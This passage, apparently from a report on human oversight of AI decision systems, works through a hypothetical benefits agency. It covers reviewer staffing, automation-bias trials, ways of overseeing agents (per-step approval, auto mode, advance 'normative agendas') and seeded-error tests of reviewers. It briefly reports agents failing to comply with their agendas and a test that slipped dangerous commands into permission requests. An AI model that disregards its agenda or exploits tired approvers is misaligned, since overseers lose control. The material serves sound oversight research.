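The agency could save the adjudicator's time by asking the original reviewer to reconsider. Prompted on all 140 disagreements, she might change her mind in half of them regardless of who was right. She would correct about 47 of her 95 errors but undo about 22 of her 45 good corrections, leaving roughly 75 errors. If she changes her mind at the same rate whether she is right or wrong, she can never do better than the system alone, and she matches it only by giving in every time. If in these cases she instead changes 80% of her wrong decisions and only 20% of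 her right ones, 33 errors remain: 19 she fails to correct, 9 she introduces, and 5 where she and the system were both wrong. To achieve that, the prompt has to include information that helps her tell her wrong decisions from her right ones, such as the overlooked April payslip, and not just the fact that the system disagrees.

The rule can also depend on which mistake does more harm. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 applicants qualify, 500 don't, and the error rates are the same in both groups. The agency refuses an application only when the reviewer and the system independently agree to refuse it. Wrongful refusals fall from 25 a day under the system alone to 2.5 on average, but wrongful grants rise from 25 to 72.5 because one mistaken decision to grant is now enough. Total errors rise from 50 to 75. The agency might still prefer this rule if a wrongful refusal makes someone lose her home, but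 it might not if it later demands the money back from people who have already spent it.

When the reviewer and the software disagree over a simple data check, the agency can often get more evidence instead of deferring to either one. If the typed income differs from the payroll record, for example, someone can ask the applicant for a payslip.

### Monitoring and pressure

A system that checks people has to monitor them. HF-05 depends on monitoring what a pilot does, and one suggested method for HF-07 is to detect stress in the pilot's voice. Pilots have reason to worry about where this monitoring could lead. *AI in Civil Aviation*, a position paper from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), argues that machine-learning systems "must not disempower pilots" and must leave them room to manoeuvre and make decisions.

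EASA's corollary on rejected proposals partly answers this objection, because the pilot can say no. But she may be less willing to refuse if the system records each refusal and her employer reads the record. The benefits agency has the same problem. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the system's, a reviewer with 100 files a day disagrees with the system 14 times on average and is right in four or five of those cases. If her manager counts each disagreement against her, the easiest way to improve her record is to guess what the system will recommend and choose that.

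On the figures above, if reviewers would otherwise prevail, this pressure would reduce the number of errors, from 100 to 50 with total obedience. That is a better argument for changing the rule on disagreements, or for asking whether the agency needs reviewers on those cases at all, than for pressing reviewers to agree. Pressing them to agree means paying for a second judgment and then discarding it, along with the 45 corrections that a good adjudicator could have used. It also weakens any claim that a person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

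The screen's design can also pressure reviewers to agree with the system. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written explanation, a tired reviewer will agree more often. The agency could ask for a short reason in both cases, or only on a random sample of files, so that the request doesn't reveal the system's answer. The adjudicator should see the two answers without knowing which came from the software.

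How much the software needs to observe depends on the check. Comparing an income figure with a payroll record requires no information about the reviewer's state of mind. Detecting stress requires listening to her voice, which may be proportionate during an emergency landing but is hard to justify for a housing benefit claim. The agency can spot a rushed decision by seeing that she refused a claim four seconds after opening the file. This is still monitoring, but it records her work rather than her voice.

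Using the results to rate staff can also bring a checker under the EU's high-risk rules. A checker that profiles reviewers loses its exemption from those rules, and a system intended to evaluate workers' performance may separately count as high-risk under the employment heading of Annex III.

Anonymous results would remove much of the pressure, but the agency would then struggle to find a reviewer who keeps misreading the same rule and needs help. A compromise is to show managers only the adjudicator's decisions, not the raw count of disagreements. Judged by the raw count, a reviewer who disagrees with the system 14 times a day and is right in five of those cases looks worse than a colleague who never disagrees and lets the same five errors through.

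## Placing human decisions and staffing them

Settling every disagreement between a reviewer and the software would take a third of the agency's reviewing hours. The agency can't put a person at every point where one might help, so it has to choose among four forms of human oversight. Its staff can approve every decision before it takes effect, review only flagged cases, sample decisions afterwards, or monitor the whole system with the power to stop it.

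The workshop white paper *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) suggests delegating more to AI when its output is easy to inspect, when people can correct errors before serious harm occurs, and when a wrong decision has limited consequences. The agency also has to consider volume and speed, because a review that delays a housing payment by three weeks can cause someone to lose her home.

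### Where to place the reviewer

Requiring a person to approve every decision before it takes effect suits decisions that are few, slow and hard to undo. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend this for high-risk and medium-risk systems. In their example, an AI system selects patients for a clinical trial and a researcher confirms the selection after considering each patient's medical history and other medicines. A trial can usually wait for this check, but they accept that the same delay could be harmful in an emergency. At the agency, approval gives reviewers a chance to correct each decision before it reaches the applicant. It fails when there are too many files, because reviewers start approving them without checking them properly, and the records don't show the change.

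Reviewing only flagged cases saves a great deal of time, but it depends on the system to flag the right ones. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe software that processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes the ones it can't handle to a person, such as those where the seriousness of the effect is in doubt. If the software confidently classes a serious reaction as non-serious, nobody sees the report.

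Suppose the agency's system flags 200 files a day, and these contain 35 of the 50 errors. About one flagged file in six is wrong, compared with one in 20 overall, so reviewers have more reason to stay alert. The other 15 errors go out without review. If the system learned from past staff decisions to count a disability allowance as income, it may make that mistake with high confidence and never flag it. The agency should therefore mix some unflagged files into the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are.

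Reviewing a random sample of decisions afterwards is cheap and delays nobody. At the usual error rate of 5%, a reviewer who reads 50 files a day and recognises every error finds two or three. This does nothing for applicants whose files contain errors but fall outside the sample, though it does show her how often the system goes wrong. Over 20 working days she would expect 50 errors in her 1,000 files at the usual rate, and 80 if the rate had risen to 8%. Sampling suits decisions that the agency can reverse without lasting damage. It is a poor safeguard against a refusal that leads to an eviction before anyone reviews the file. It is also a poor safeguard against rare faults, since one that affected a single file in 1,000 would appear in her sample only about once every 20 working days.

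Supervision with the power to stop suits fast systems and faults that affect many cases at once. When the agency's new form led the system to treat monthly income as weekly, a supervisor watching the refusal rate could have halted it that morning. But she needs time to act. If the system sends out 125 decisions an hour and a fault makes half of them wrong, 125 wrong decisions will have gone out by the time she notices two hours later. If the system sends all 1,000 at six in the morning, she can't stop any of them.

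She may also hesitate to call a halt, since a false alarm would leave the agency with a day's undecided applications. It helps to agree beforehand what rise in refusals justifies a halt, and to let her act on it without asking permission. She still won't notice isolated errors, such as when the payslip belongs to the applicant's brother.

### How many reviewers the agency needs

Suppose a proper review takes six minutes on average, and each reviewer has six productive hours a day after breaks, meetings and calls. Reviewing the day's 1,000 files takes 100 hours, so the agency needs 17 reviewers. The ten it employs have 3.6 minutes for each file, less than the 4.2 minutes a full seven-hour day would allow, and five reviewers would have 1.8 minutes.

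| Arrangement | Files read each day | Hours of work | Staff needed | Errors in files that nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every decision | 1,000 | 100 | 17 | 0 |
| Review flagged cases | 200 | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| Sample afterwards | 50 | 5 | 1 | 47 or 48 |
| Supervise and stop | None routinely | 8, spent watching | 2 | 50 |

Reviewers can miss errors in the files they read, so having them read more files may not correct more errors. Five reviewers could spend nine minutes on each of the 200 flagged files. If they caught 80% of the 35 errors there, they would correct 28. If they read every file instead, they would have 1.8 minutes for each and would need to catch 28 of all 50 errors, or 56%, to do as well. If opening the documents took a minute, they would have 48 seconds to assess each file.

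They could also allocate review time by how much harm a mistake would do. If 300 of the 1,000 recommendations are refusals, five reviewers can spend six minutes on each refusal and check only a sample of the grants. The agency would then be making solely automated grants, so it would need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR or, in the United Kingdom, the safeguards in Article 22C.

The six minutes must be the mean time per file. If 80% of files take three minutes and 20% take 18, the mean is six, although the typical file takes three. A manager who planned around the typical file would hire nine reviewers, and they would run out of time on the difficult files, where mistakes are probably most common. If illness and holidays keep each reviewer away for 15% of working days, the agency has to employ 20 to have 17 at work.

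Any estimate of the time the system saves should account for review time. Wu and colleagues warn that an apparent productivity gain can reflect work that has moved elsewhere. If staff took 15 minutes to decide an application unaided, 1,000 applications would take 250 hours. Using the system and reviewing each application for six minutes would save 150 hours. Cutting each review to 1.8 minutes would appear to save 220 hours, but the extra 70 would come entirely from checking less.

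### What a reviewer needs

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A competent reviewer at the agency could decide the case without the system's recommendation. By contrast, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), gives the example of people who have an AI system write software for them but may not know enough about software to review the result. Similarly, a clerk at the agency may know how to use the system but not know the benefit rules.

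Training should teach reviewers the errors their system tends to make. X0PA, a recruitment software company whose practice IMDA describes, teaches its users that the system may misread unusual career paths. The agency's reviewers would need to know that their system scores self-employed people's accounts too low, and would need new training whenever an update changed its weaknesses.

Kandikatla and Radeljić describe authority as the independence to question and challenge the system's outputs. Requiring a manager's permission for every override undermines that independence. Suppose asking for permission takes 12 minutes, long enough to review two other files. Accepting the recommendation takes no extra time, so a reviewer who is behind will ask only about the most blatant errors.

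The rule also lets only the manager change the result, even though only the reviewer has considered the evidence. Unless the manager opens the file herself, neither of them meets the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful human involvement.

Managers have reason to worry about overrides, since reviewers sometimes reject sound recommendations. But if only overrides are checked, every wrong approval is missed and reviewers learn that approving causes them less trouble. It would be better to check a random sample of both approvals and overrides after reviewers have decided. A second signature may be sensible for a decision such as a very large back payment, as long as the agency requires it whether the reviewer or the system proposed the payment.

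Time is the easiest of these conditions to take away, because a manager can do it without changing the oversight policy. A target of 200 files a day leaves each reviewer 1.8 minutes per file, even if her job description requires careful scrutiny.

### Keeping reviewers able to review

A competent reviewer can lose that competence on the job. Wu and colleagues argue that organisations most readily delegate tasks that are frequent, well defined and easy to check, and that junior staff develop their judgment by doing those same tasks. Someone who has worked out 2,000 entitlements by hand may sense at once that a figure is wrong, while a successor who has only compared recommendations with summaries may not, even when following the same written procedure.

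This is plausible, but Wu and colleagues base it on discussion and do not measure anyone's loss of skill. They call for repeated observation over time, which ordinary statistics on AI don't provide. In Singapore, 70.7% of firms that had adopted AI reported higher worker productivity, but the figures don't include the full cost of checking the output or show what happens to workers' skills in the long run.

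The agency could measure this itself. Every few months, reviewers could decide a set of past applications without seeing any recommendation, and the agency could compare their accuracy across rounds. The sets would have to be equally difficult, and the agency would have to allow for changes in the benefit rules.

Wu and colleagues recommend giving workers enough substantive review work, and enough exposure to the AI's failures, to keep their skills current. This takes staff time. If reviewers decided 50 of the 1,000 daily files unaided, taking 15 minutes each instead of six, the agency would need another 7.5 staff hours a day, or slightly more than one extra reviewer. In return, it would have people who could keep deciding claims if the system failed. IMDA also links the loss of what it calls "tradecraft" to business continuity.

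### Approving every step of an agent

Until now the agency's system has made one recommendation per application. An AI agent takes many steps towards a goal, with little human involvement between them. Suppose the agency replaces its system with an agent that requests payslips, writes to employers, updates records and drafts letters, taking 12 steps per application. If a person had to approve each step, the agency would need 12,000 approvals a day. At 30 seconds each, these would take 100 hours, the same as spending six minutes reviewing each application. The reviewer would also see only part of the case at a time.

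The AI company Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of requests for permission to carry out an action. That doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the actions are probably safe. However, users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections may reflect taste more than danger, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans more closely than single commands.

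Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The share who blocked it was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

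Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who click quickly also get through more requests. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which could have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the study in support of auto mode, a feature that replaces most permission requests with an automated check. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who relies on step-by-step approval, because the commands were clearly dangerous and most people let them through.

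Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked six of the 116 it allowed. Requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks safe ones. Auto mode is also one AI system checking another, which is not human oversight. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

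Many users were already avoiding the permission requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. Its earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. In effect, they move from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop"). This could be a good use of their attention, but only if they interrupt at the right moments, and the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they do.

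### Whether Article 14 fits agents

Even a reviewer who never tired might struggle to oversee an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14(4) of the AI Act presupposes a form of control that is hard to establish for agents. To monitor and override an agent under that paragraph, people must understand what it is doing while it acts and be able to halt or reverse it. But agents can work faster than people can follow, and several may interact.

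Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that emergency stops and rollbacks solve this. An emergency stop triggered by certain events works only if someone has specified those events in advance, which is difficult when an agent meets situations nobody foresaw. A rollback needs a safe state to return to. The agency could restore an income record its agent had altered, but it couldn't recall a letter telling an employer that one of his staff had claimed benefits. Where effective oversight is possible, it may be so expensive that the agent is no longer worth using.

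They also argue that Article 26 doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to put complex oversight measures into practice, even if the provider has specified them. This is open to dispute, because the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, which can include these measures. But the instructions for an agent sold to many kinds of organisation are unlikely to cover housing benefit in much detail.

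Their argument doesn't apply to every agent, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems and, as they point out, not every agent is high-risk. Paragraph 4 also requires the five abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for oversight that doesn't follow each step. The problem is most severe when a high-risk agent can take irreversible actions, but a deployer can limit those actions before the agent starts.

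### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop this idea into a reply. They argue that intervening in an agent's individual actions defeats the purpose of using one, while reviewing its overall results can come too late to prevent harm. The person who delegates the work should therefore also exercise oversight in advance, through a written "normative agenda". It typically has four kinds of content, which the agency could fill in like this:

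1. *Purposes.* The agent gathers evidence and prepares a recommendation.
2. *Boundaries.* It may ask applicants for documents, but it may not send a refusal.
3. *Considerations.* A gap in a self-employed person's accounts is not in itself evidence that she doesn't qualify.
4. *Escalation conditions.* The agent hands the case to a reviewer if two documents conflict or the applicant mentions an eviction.

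Afterwards, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues illustrate why with an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision. She would object to this pattern, which, like the agency's high refusal rate for self-employed applicants, can't be seen in any single case.

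Baum and colleagues assign responsibility according to how the method fails. If the agency writes a poor agenda, or nobody reads the records of what the agent did, they mainly hold the person who delegated the work responsible. If the software fails to turn the agenda into something the agent can follow, or the agent does not comply, they make the provider answerable. They regard non-compliance as the failure most clearly documented in experience with deployed agents.

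Oversight in advance handles an agent's speed better than it handles unforeseen situations. Someone has to think of an escalation condition beforehand, as with the trigger for an emergency stop. Revising the agenda after an inspection comes too late for the first applicant the agent harms.

Forbidding an agent from taking an irreversible action is safer than trying to predict when it should ask a human. A ban on sending refusals applies even in situations nobody foresaw, whereas an instruction to ask about "unusual" cases depends on the agent to recognize them. Removing the agent's access to outgoing mail makes the ban stronger. For higher-risk actions, IMDA recommends building such limits into the system instead of relying on instructions to the agent.

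Baum and colleagues present advance oversight as a complement to intervention, so people who can step in are still needed. They conclude that an organisation should postpone using an agent if it can't make the agent follow and reveal its agenda well enough. They consider the approach arguably in line with Article 14, but leave open whether an agent that failed their conditions would breach it. Their account is philosophical, and they do not test whether agendas reduce harm in practice.

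### Choosing an agent's approval points

Singapore's framework, which is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, suggests four kinds of points at which an agent should stop and ask for human approval.

| Kind of action | IMDA's examples | Possible use at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in health care or law | Refusing a claim |
| Irreversible | Deleting data permanently; sending communications; making payments | Telling an employer about a claim |
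| Unusual | Opening a database outside the agent's work; choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | Requesting medical records for a claim that depends only on income |
| Defined by the user | Purchases above an amount the user has chosen | Payments above a limit set by the benefits manager |

Read literally, this list would require approval for all 1,000 decisions, because every application ends in a letter. At six minutes each, the agency would again need 17 reviewers. Even an email asking for a missing payslip would need approval because it is irreversible, though it is hardly worth a reviewer's attention. The agency would do better to require approval for actions that are both hard to undo and seriously harmful if wrong. These would include the 300 refusals, which five reviewers can read properly, and any letter that discloses a claim to an employer. Fixed limits and sampling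 would have to cover most of the rest.

IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. A reviewer can approve or reject a straightforward action, but for a plan it may be more useful to let her edit it. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification for either decision.

Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, is one of IMDA's case studies. It explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language. An approval to edit files lasts for one session, but an approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. Permanent approvals reduce the number of requests, but one given in a hurry can have effects for months. CodeBuddy reduces this risk by asking again if a later command looks suspicious.

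IMDA suggests tracking response times and override rates for signs that reviewers have stopped paying attention, though a low override rate can also mean that the agent is usually right. If no reviewer is available, IMDA recommends that the system deny the action by default. The agency's refusal letters would then wait in a queue, and someone would have to check it for urgent cases, such as an applicant whose landlord has set an eviction date.

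## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The agency's staffing plan assumed that reviewers given nine minutes per flagged file would catch 80% of the errors, but nobody had measured this. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) advise anyone who sees the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the person has and whether any evidence shows it. Experiments with doctors, recruiters and bank staff have tested the effect of human oversight, but not of mutual validation.

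### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) set out the study's protocol in advance.

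*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20.

This average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases contained no planted error. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those. Some physicians never saw the errors, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

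The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than no advice. Its error rate was also much higher than the agency's. A physician who finds one bad recommendation among six has good reason to doubt the rest, but a reviewer at the agency has less reason for suspicion because only one recommendation in 20 is wrong.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) compared physicians' answers with and without help from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and judged whether the cited sources supported it. They could then change their own answer.

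The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. CORA's citations seem to have influenced many of these changes. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported it. The numbers are small and the physicians judged the support themselves, so the difference doesn't prove that the citations caused them to switch.

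The published counts also show that CORA was wrong in those 48 decisions and in 44 others where the physician had also started out wrong, so on its own it was right in 644 of 736, or 87.5%. The physicians would therefore have scored about five points higher by copying all of its answers. A hospital that compared physicians using CORA only with unaided physicians would have seen a gain of almost 12 points, but not that CORA did better alone.

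### Professionals who largely ignored the advice

Reviewers can also fail by trusting a system too little. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Part of their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task, which tested job applicants on adding up numbers and loan applicants on returning borrowed money.

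One group decided without AI. Another received grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. A third received grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

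The grades still influenced participants. Without AI, they favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians. So participants ignored much of the sound advice and still let through some of the system's discrimination. The Joint Research Centre's own account of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

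Choosing between two strangers on six characteristics is different from checking a benefit claim against its documents. The pay also gave participants a reason to follow the discriminatory system, which was more accurate in the researchers' own checks (about 92%, compared with 85% for the fair one). That incentive may be realistic, because in follow-up interviews professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The agency should therefore check both how many of its reviewers' overrides are right and whether the overrides favour some groups of applicants.

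### People and AI together compared with either alone

Research before these experiments had already cast doubt on the idea that a person and an AI system will do better together than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of the scores' typical spread. A value of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

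*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better (−0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that combinations also tended to do well at creating content and badly at making decisions, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

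*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone, as *AI Consilium* (2026) reports in its review of such trials.

The newest analysis is much larger and finds the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and nearly all absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results for which researchers also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). The other 1,784 results (91%) can't show whether adding a person improved on the AI alone.

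AI agents searched for these papers, selected them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also vary widely between experiments, so an average of −0.35 doesn't predict what will happen in a particular office. The repeated pattern is still a warning for the benefits agency. If its system is wrong on 5% of applications and its reviewers would be wrong on 10% working alone, the agency is in the group where adding a person usually makes decisions worse.

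Combinations of people and AI gained more when each handled different parts of a task. For example, the agency could have the system add up an applicant's payments while a reviewer judges whether her explanation for a gap in her accounts is credible. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

People do sometimes correct algorithms. A Parliament Magazine article that calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight mentions British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. The agency can't tell from any of this whether its own reviewers catch errors.

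### Whether the usual remedies work

An obvious remedy is to have the system explain its recommendations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist received 20 real cases, with a short description and at least one scan for each case. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

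Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those given the single diagnosis. The list of five diagnoses gave no clear benefit over working without AI. The step-by-step reasoning also made wrong advice more persuasive. When both GPT-4's leading diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 80% of answers in the reasoning group followed the diagnosis, compared with about 30% in each of the other two AI groups.

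GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than a diagnosis alone did. Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being slightly more accurate in that format. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

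Other experiments are less encouraging. Jabbour and colleagues, whose experiment is summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. The article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

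Explanations may work better when people are later told the correct answer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten of them had conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants received both explanations and this feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30), although the interval included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than that baseline (*g* = −0.31).

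None of the studies in that reanalysis randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so the difference may have another cause. Feedback is still worth trying at the agency, because its reviewers rarely learn whether their decisions were right. They see some of their wrongful refusals on appeal but almost none of their wrongful grants.

It is harder to judge whether training helps. All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken the 20-hour course, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but it does show that a training certificate is poor evidence that someone will catch errors. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment was much shorter than the course, and it also didn't make participants follow the discriminatory system less than the fair one.

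Better evidence supports showing reviewers how reliable each recommendation is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, three cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical reliability rating with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

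The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which one helped. The ratings were averages from three other language models, so they can reveal a mistake that only ChatGPT makes, but not one that all four models share. If the agency's system and the models rating it all counted a disability allowance as income, a green light would make the reviewer more confident in a wrong refusal.

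The agency could also make reviewers decide before they see the recommendation. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Both orders led to better results than conventional resources, but working with the AI was not clearly better than using the AI alone. A review of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

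This is weak evidence that deciding first improves accuracy, but it does leave a useful record of what the reviewer thought before the system influenced her. The agency should keep that first answer even if she changes it, since it shows how accurate she is without the system.

### Hit rate and false override rate

Walter (2023) argued in a policy brief that organisations should use human overseers only where they have proved effective for the case at hand. For the agency, proof requires two measurements:

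- The *hit rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct.
- The *false override rate* is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly change.

Both are necessary because a reviewer can achieve a perfect hit rate by reversing everything. If the system makes *E* errors in *N* applications, the hit rate is *H* and the false override rate is *F*, then:

wrong decisions after review = *E*(1 − *H*) + (*N* − *E*)*F*

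The first term is the number of errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the number they add. Reviewers still have to correct more errors than they add, so *EH* must now be larger than (*N* − *E*)*F*.

The false override rate is fairly easy to measure on ordinary files, because every override is recorded. Someone can decide those cases again and count how many overrides were wrong. Missed errors are harder to find, because a wrong recommendation that a reviewer approves looks just like a correct one. To find 100 of them among ordinary files, the agency would have to decide about 2,000 applications again from the documents, which would take 500 hours at 15 minutes each. Testing with seeded errors takes much less time because the agency already knows where they are.

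### Running a seeded-error test

The agency could run the test over 20 working days:

1. *Establish the right answers.* Two experienced assessors separately decide a set of closed applications from the original documents, without seeing the system's recommendations. A third settles any disagreement. Discarding the disputed files instead would make the test too easy.
2. *Prepare the errors.* The agency attaches a wrong recommendation to 100 of these files. It copies the kinds of mistake that the system has really made, in roughly the same proportions, and gives each one the usual explanation and score.
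3. *Place them in the queue.* Reviewers receive five seeded files a day among their ordinary ones, on the same screen and with the same daily target. A quiet room with unlimited time would test a different job.
4. *Count the hits.* A hit means that the reviewer reached the right decision. The agency records it separately if she only asked for more evidence.
5. *Check the overrides.* Assessors decide again all the ordinary files that reviewers overrode during part of the test, without knowing which answer came from whom.
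6. *Measure the system and the reviewers separately.* The agency draws a random sample of ordinary closed files, establishes the right answers as before, and scores the system's recommendations against them. Reviewers who have not seen these files decide them without recommendations.

The last step provides the comparison that most experiments leave out. It also takes the most time, since reviewers would need 125 hours to check 500 files at 15 minutes each, not counting the assessors' time. If reviewers got 10% of the 500 wrong, the 95% interval for their error rate would be about 8% to 13%.

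Suppose the reviewers catch 70 of the 100 seeded errors. The 95% interval for the hit rate then runs from about 60% to 78%. If they also wrongly override 3% of correct recommendations, the agency can expect these results each day:

| Who decides | Wrong decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The system alone | 50 |
| Reviewers alone, if they are wrong on 10% | 100 |
| Reviewers with the system | 15 missed + 28.5 added = 43.5 |

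Reviewers correct 35 of the 50 errors but wrongly override 3% of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds 28.5 new errors. The net gain is 6.5 fewer wrong decisions a day. This small gain counts as synergy by Gaube and colleagues' definition, but it disappears at a false override rate of about 3.7% (35 divided by 950).

The uncertainty matters a great deal because the margin is so narrow. At the ends of the interval for the hit rate, reviewers would correct about 30 or 39 errors, so the net gain could be from about 2 to 11. The agency would need to measure the false override rate even more carefully. Even if it examined 1,000 correct recommendations and found 30 false overrides, the interval would be about 2.1% to 4.3%, which is too wide to show whether review did more good than harm.

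Distinguishing 3% from 3.7% would require about 2,400 correct recommendations, or two and a half days of ordinary files. Reviewers would override about 160 files in that time, including the ones they were right to change. Checking all 160 at ten minutes each would take about 27 hours, which is feasible.

The raw score from a test can be misleading if the test contains a larger share of errors than reviewers see in practice. Suppose the agency tested reviewers on 100 wrong recommendations and 100 correct ones. If they caught 70 of the wrong ones and overrode three of the correct ones, they would make 167 right decisions out of 200, or 83.5%. Because the system was right in only 50% of these cases, review would appear to add 33.5 percentage points. With the agency's real mix of 50 wrong and 950 correct recommendations, reviewers performing at the same rates would raise accuracy only from 95%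 to 95.65%. The same caution applies to the physician trials in which half the cases contained errors.

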